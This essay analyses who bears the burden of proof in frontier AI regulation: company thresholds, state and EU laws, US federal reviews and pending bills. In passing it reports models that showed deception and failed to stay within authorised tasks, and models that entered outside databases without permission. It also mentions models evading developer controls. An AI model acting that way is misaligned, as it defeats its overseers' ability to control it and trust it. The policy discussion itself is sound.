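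DeepMind partly allows for progress between tests by setting alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert level for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Suppose the ability is the length of task a model can carry out alone, which doubles every seven months, and the company tests every six months. The ability grows by a factor of about 1.8 between tests, so the alert level can be no higher than 55% of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every four months, the alert level has to fall to 35%. If the company kept it at 55%, a model could pass the dangerous level before the next test without the company noticing.

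Once a model is capable of doing harm, its developer needs a different safety argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the main alternatives, which are to argue that safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not try to do harm. Both are harder to support, especially the second, which behavioural tests alone cannot settle.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

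Many developers have policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify the safeguards required once a model reaches one. The company doesn't have to prove anything further while a model is below the threshold. Once the model reaches it, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough, but it usually decides for itself whether they are.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

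This decision is better evidence that a company takes its tests seriously than any published policy, because it delayed a product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so it could lower the standard if a competitor pulled ahead.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the document an American company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

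A threshold that depends on a forecast can trigger precautions before models are capable enough to cause the harm in question. Another year of trouble-free use would then do little to justify removing the precautions, because they were a response to the forecast rather than to trouble in use. Anthropic would need evidence against the forecast, such as several successive models that improved more slowly than expected, and it would be wise to decide in advance how much more slowly.

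### Laws in California, New York, Illinois and Europe

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

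Developers don't need California's permission to release a model, so SB 53 leaves no restriction to lift. In legal terms, they have a duty to produce evidence but no duty to persuade anyone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government some means of checking them. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

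New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If it fails, it may still sell the model, but it must test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

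The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold. After six months, a company with objective, detailed and new reasons may ask the Commission to reconsider the designation. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

### A federal review with unpublished terms

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order creating a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to review the models most capable of cyberattacks before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

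That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. The models went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

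A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Recklessness may be a good reason to distrust a company, but Anthropic cannot tell from that accusation what evidence would restore access.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had disagreed with Anthropic over regulation, also opposed the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them predicting that arbitrary and unexplained controls would make companies slow down new models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, complained that few facts about the decision were public and called on Congress to pass a law.

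By July the Trump administration was choosing which organisations could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official said the administration did not approve releases. In August it completed a framework for testing models but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

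A company can bear the burden of proof without the public knowing what standard it has to meet. The government has good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass them and attackers could look for gaps. Those reasons do not justify hiding the standard or the appeals process. The FDA, for example, protects companies' trade secrets but publishes guidance on what a drug trial has to show.

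On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding.

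The companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December and settle control standards in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards are settled. This could be useful if they help write the standards, but auditors paid by the companies have a reason to prefer easy ones.

### The bills before Congress

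Congress has not enacted a permanent system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Of the proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to American drug law as it has stood since 1962, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer whose model the government blocked would have no such standard to meet.

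The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their capabilities grew. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would start much sooner, which is sensible. At the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, the length of the tasks AI agents can carry out alone would grow about sixfold in 18 months.

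Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which puts the burden of proof on the government. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

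Commerce would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

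The draft sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but describes its likelihood with words such as "imminent". If evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people next year, the expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the draft's threshold. A judge could still reasonably decide that a harm with a 5% chance of happening next year is not imminent. The Supreme Court's benzene standard had the same weakness. Commerce would also have to make its case about a model that the developer understands far better than it does.

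Still, two of Anthropic's models had just gone offline after a letter from the Commerce Department, so the company had reason to want a judge involved. A court has to hear both sides and explain its decision, and the losing side can appeal. A compromise would let the regulator suspend a model immediately for, say, two weeks, but require the regulator to persuade a judge to extend the suspension. That would protect the public while officials gathered evidence, and the suspension would end if they found too little.

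Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill after the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz thinks the company still missed the draft's central problem.

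| Arrangement | Who must persuade whom | Standard | Main evidence | What would lift a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | The company must persuade itself | Its own policy | Its own tests and forecasts | Safeguards or results that the company accepts |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, but developers must disclose | None for release | Published reports and incident reports | There is none to lift |
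| EU AI Act | The developer must persuade the Commission | The model is an exception and poses no systemic risk | The developer's arguments about its model | A successful rebuttal; for designated models, a review after six months |
| US federal review | The developer must in practice satisfy the administration | Unpublished as of October 2026 | Government testing | Unpublished as of October 2026 |
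| MONITOR Act (bill) | The developer must persuade the regulator | Approval | Independent evaluations | Approval of the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The regulator must decide to block | No binding federal safety standard | Independent evaluations | No federal safety standard to meet |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer must satisfy the regulator | Government safety standards | Tests by government evaluators | Meeting those standards |
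| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must persuade a judge | An imminent risk of large, listed harms | The government's own case | None starts unless the judge agrees |

The EU's rule for designated models is the clearest of these about how a restriction ends. It specifies who may ask for a review, when, and with what kind of reasons, but not how much safe use would count as a new reason. Under MONITOR or SAFE, each approval would free one model, which suits a technology whose safety record goes out of date quickly. Congress would need to set a separate date and test for ending the approval requirement itself, because approving models one by one does not settle when that should happen.

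### Rules that produce evidence

A draft executive order that leaked in 2025 described SB 53 as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. A year later, *Trust but Verify* cited models that had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. These incidents are good evidence that the risk of cyberattacks is more than speculative, but they are little evidence of whether models could help make a biological weapon.

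Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma is less severe for rules that also produce evidence. The first edition of their report, in January 2025, mentioned two kinds of policy that might ease it. One kind triggers precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, which leaves the burden of proof on whoever fears the harm. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

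Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help people find evidence, and conclude that the EU and six countries, including the United States and China, could all do much more. They also warn that existing evidence is skewed, because harms that are easy to measure or resemble earlier ones get more attention, and companies choose what to disclose.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) make compatible proposals in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

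Mandatory reporting rules make a harm-free record more informative by lowering *s*, the chance that a dangerous technology would show no harm. Suppose a dangerous model would cause two serious incidents a year, and each has a 30% chance of becoming known without a reporting law and an 80% chance with one. The chance of a year with no known incidents is then 49% without the law and 4% with it. After such a year, someone who started with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous would lower it to 11% without the law and 1% with it. A company that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to support mandatory reporting.

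Incident reports would still reveal little about capability-dependent harms, which is why supporters of stricter measures are not satisfied with disclosure.

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

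Unlike many calls for a restriction, the statement specifies what would end the restriction. The burden of proof is on those who want to build superintelligence. The standard is very high, but it is vague because the statement gives no figure for a broad consensus and does not specify whose opinion counts. If 70% of AI researchers thought the project safe and 30% thought it would probably kill everyone, supporters and opponents could each claim the evidence favoured them.

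Requiring public support is reasonable even if scientists agree, because the risk would fall on many people who never chose to use the technology. But a survey showing support would not be evidence of safety, so neither condition can replace the other.

Like other outright bans, this one could also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. They could study weaker systems and develop better ways to inspect them, but they would still have to show that the results applied to the banned systems. The ban might last for decades as a result, which its supporters might accept if they think the possible loss is large enough.

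Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to ban superintelligence. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposal or on two others about AI.

### The case against licensing

Getting a licence takes money and time, and much of the expense is the same for small and large developers. If the paperwork and tests cost $5 million, they add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 25% to the cost of a $20 million model. The delay may matter more than the expense. One round of Barrett and colleagues' review took three months of part-time work, and a full exchange with the developer would have taken longer.

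These costs are a good reason to exempt small developers whose models are far from dangerous. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold would be a poor way to decide who needs a licence, since a small company could build or copy a dangerous model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the strongest models. Licensing can also concentrate power in the government, because an official who can withhold approval without giving reasons could favour one company or punish another, even if the original purpose was safety. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but they would do less to reduce the advantage of large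 companies that can afford to comply.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits, Hashim reports. A regulator can prevent this by licensing or choosing the evaluators, but it then takes on more of the power that Howard fears.

The law also has to define which models need a licence. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone uses a model, but an unreliable guide to what the model can do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model just reaches the EU's threshold, another company could match its performance three years later with about a twenty-third of the computing power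 and escape the presumption.

A test of dangerous abilities would be a better basis for requiring a licence, but somebody has to decide which models to test. Computing power can serve as an easy first filter, provided that the regulator can add a dangerous model below the threshold and a developer can challenge the inclusion of a harmless one above it.
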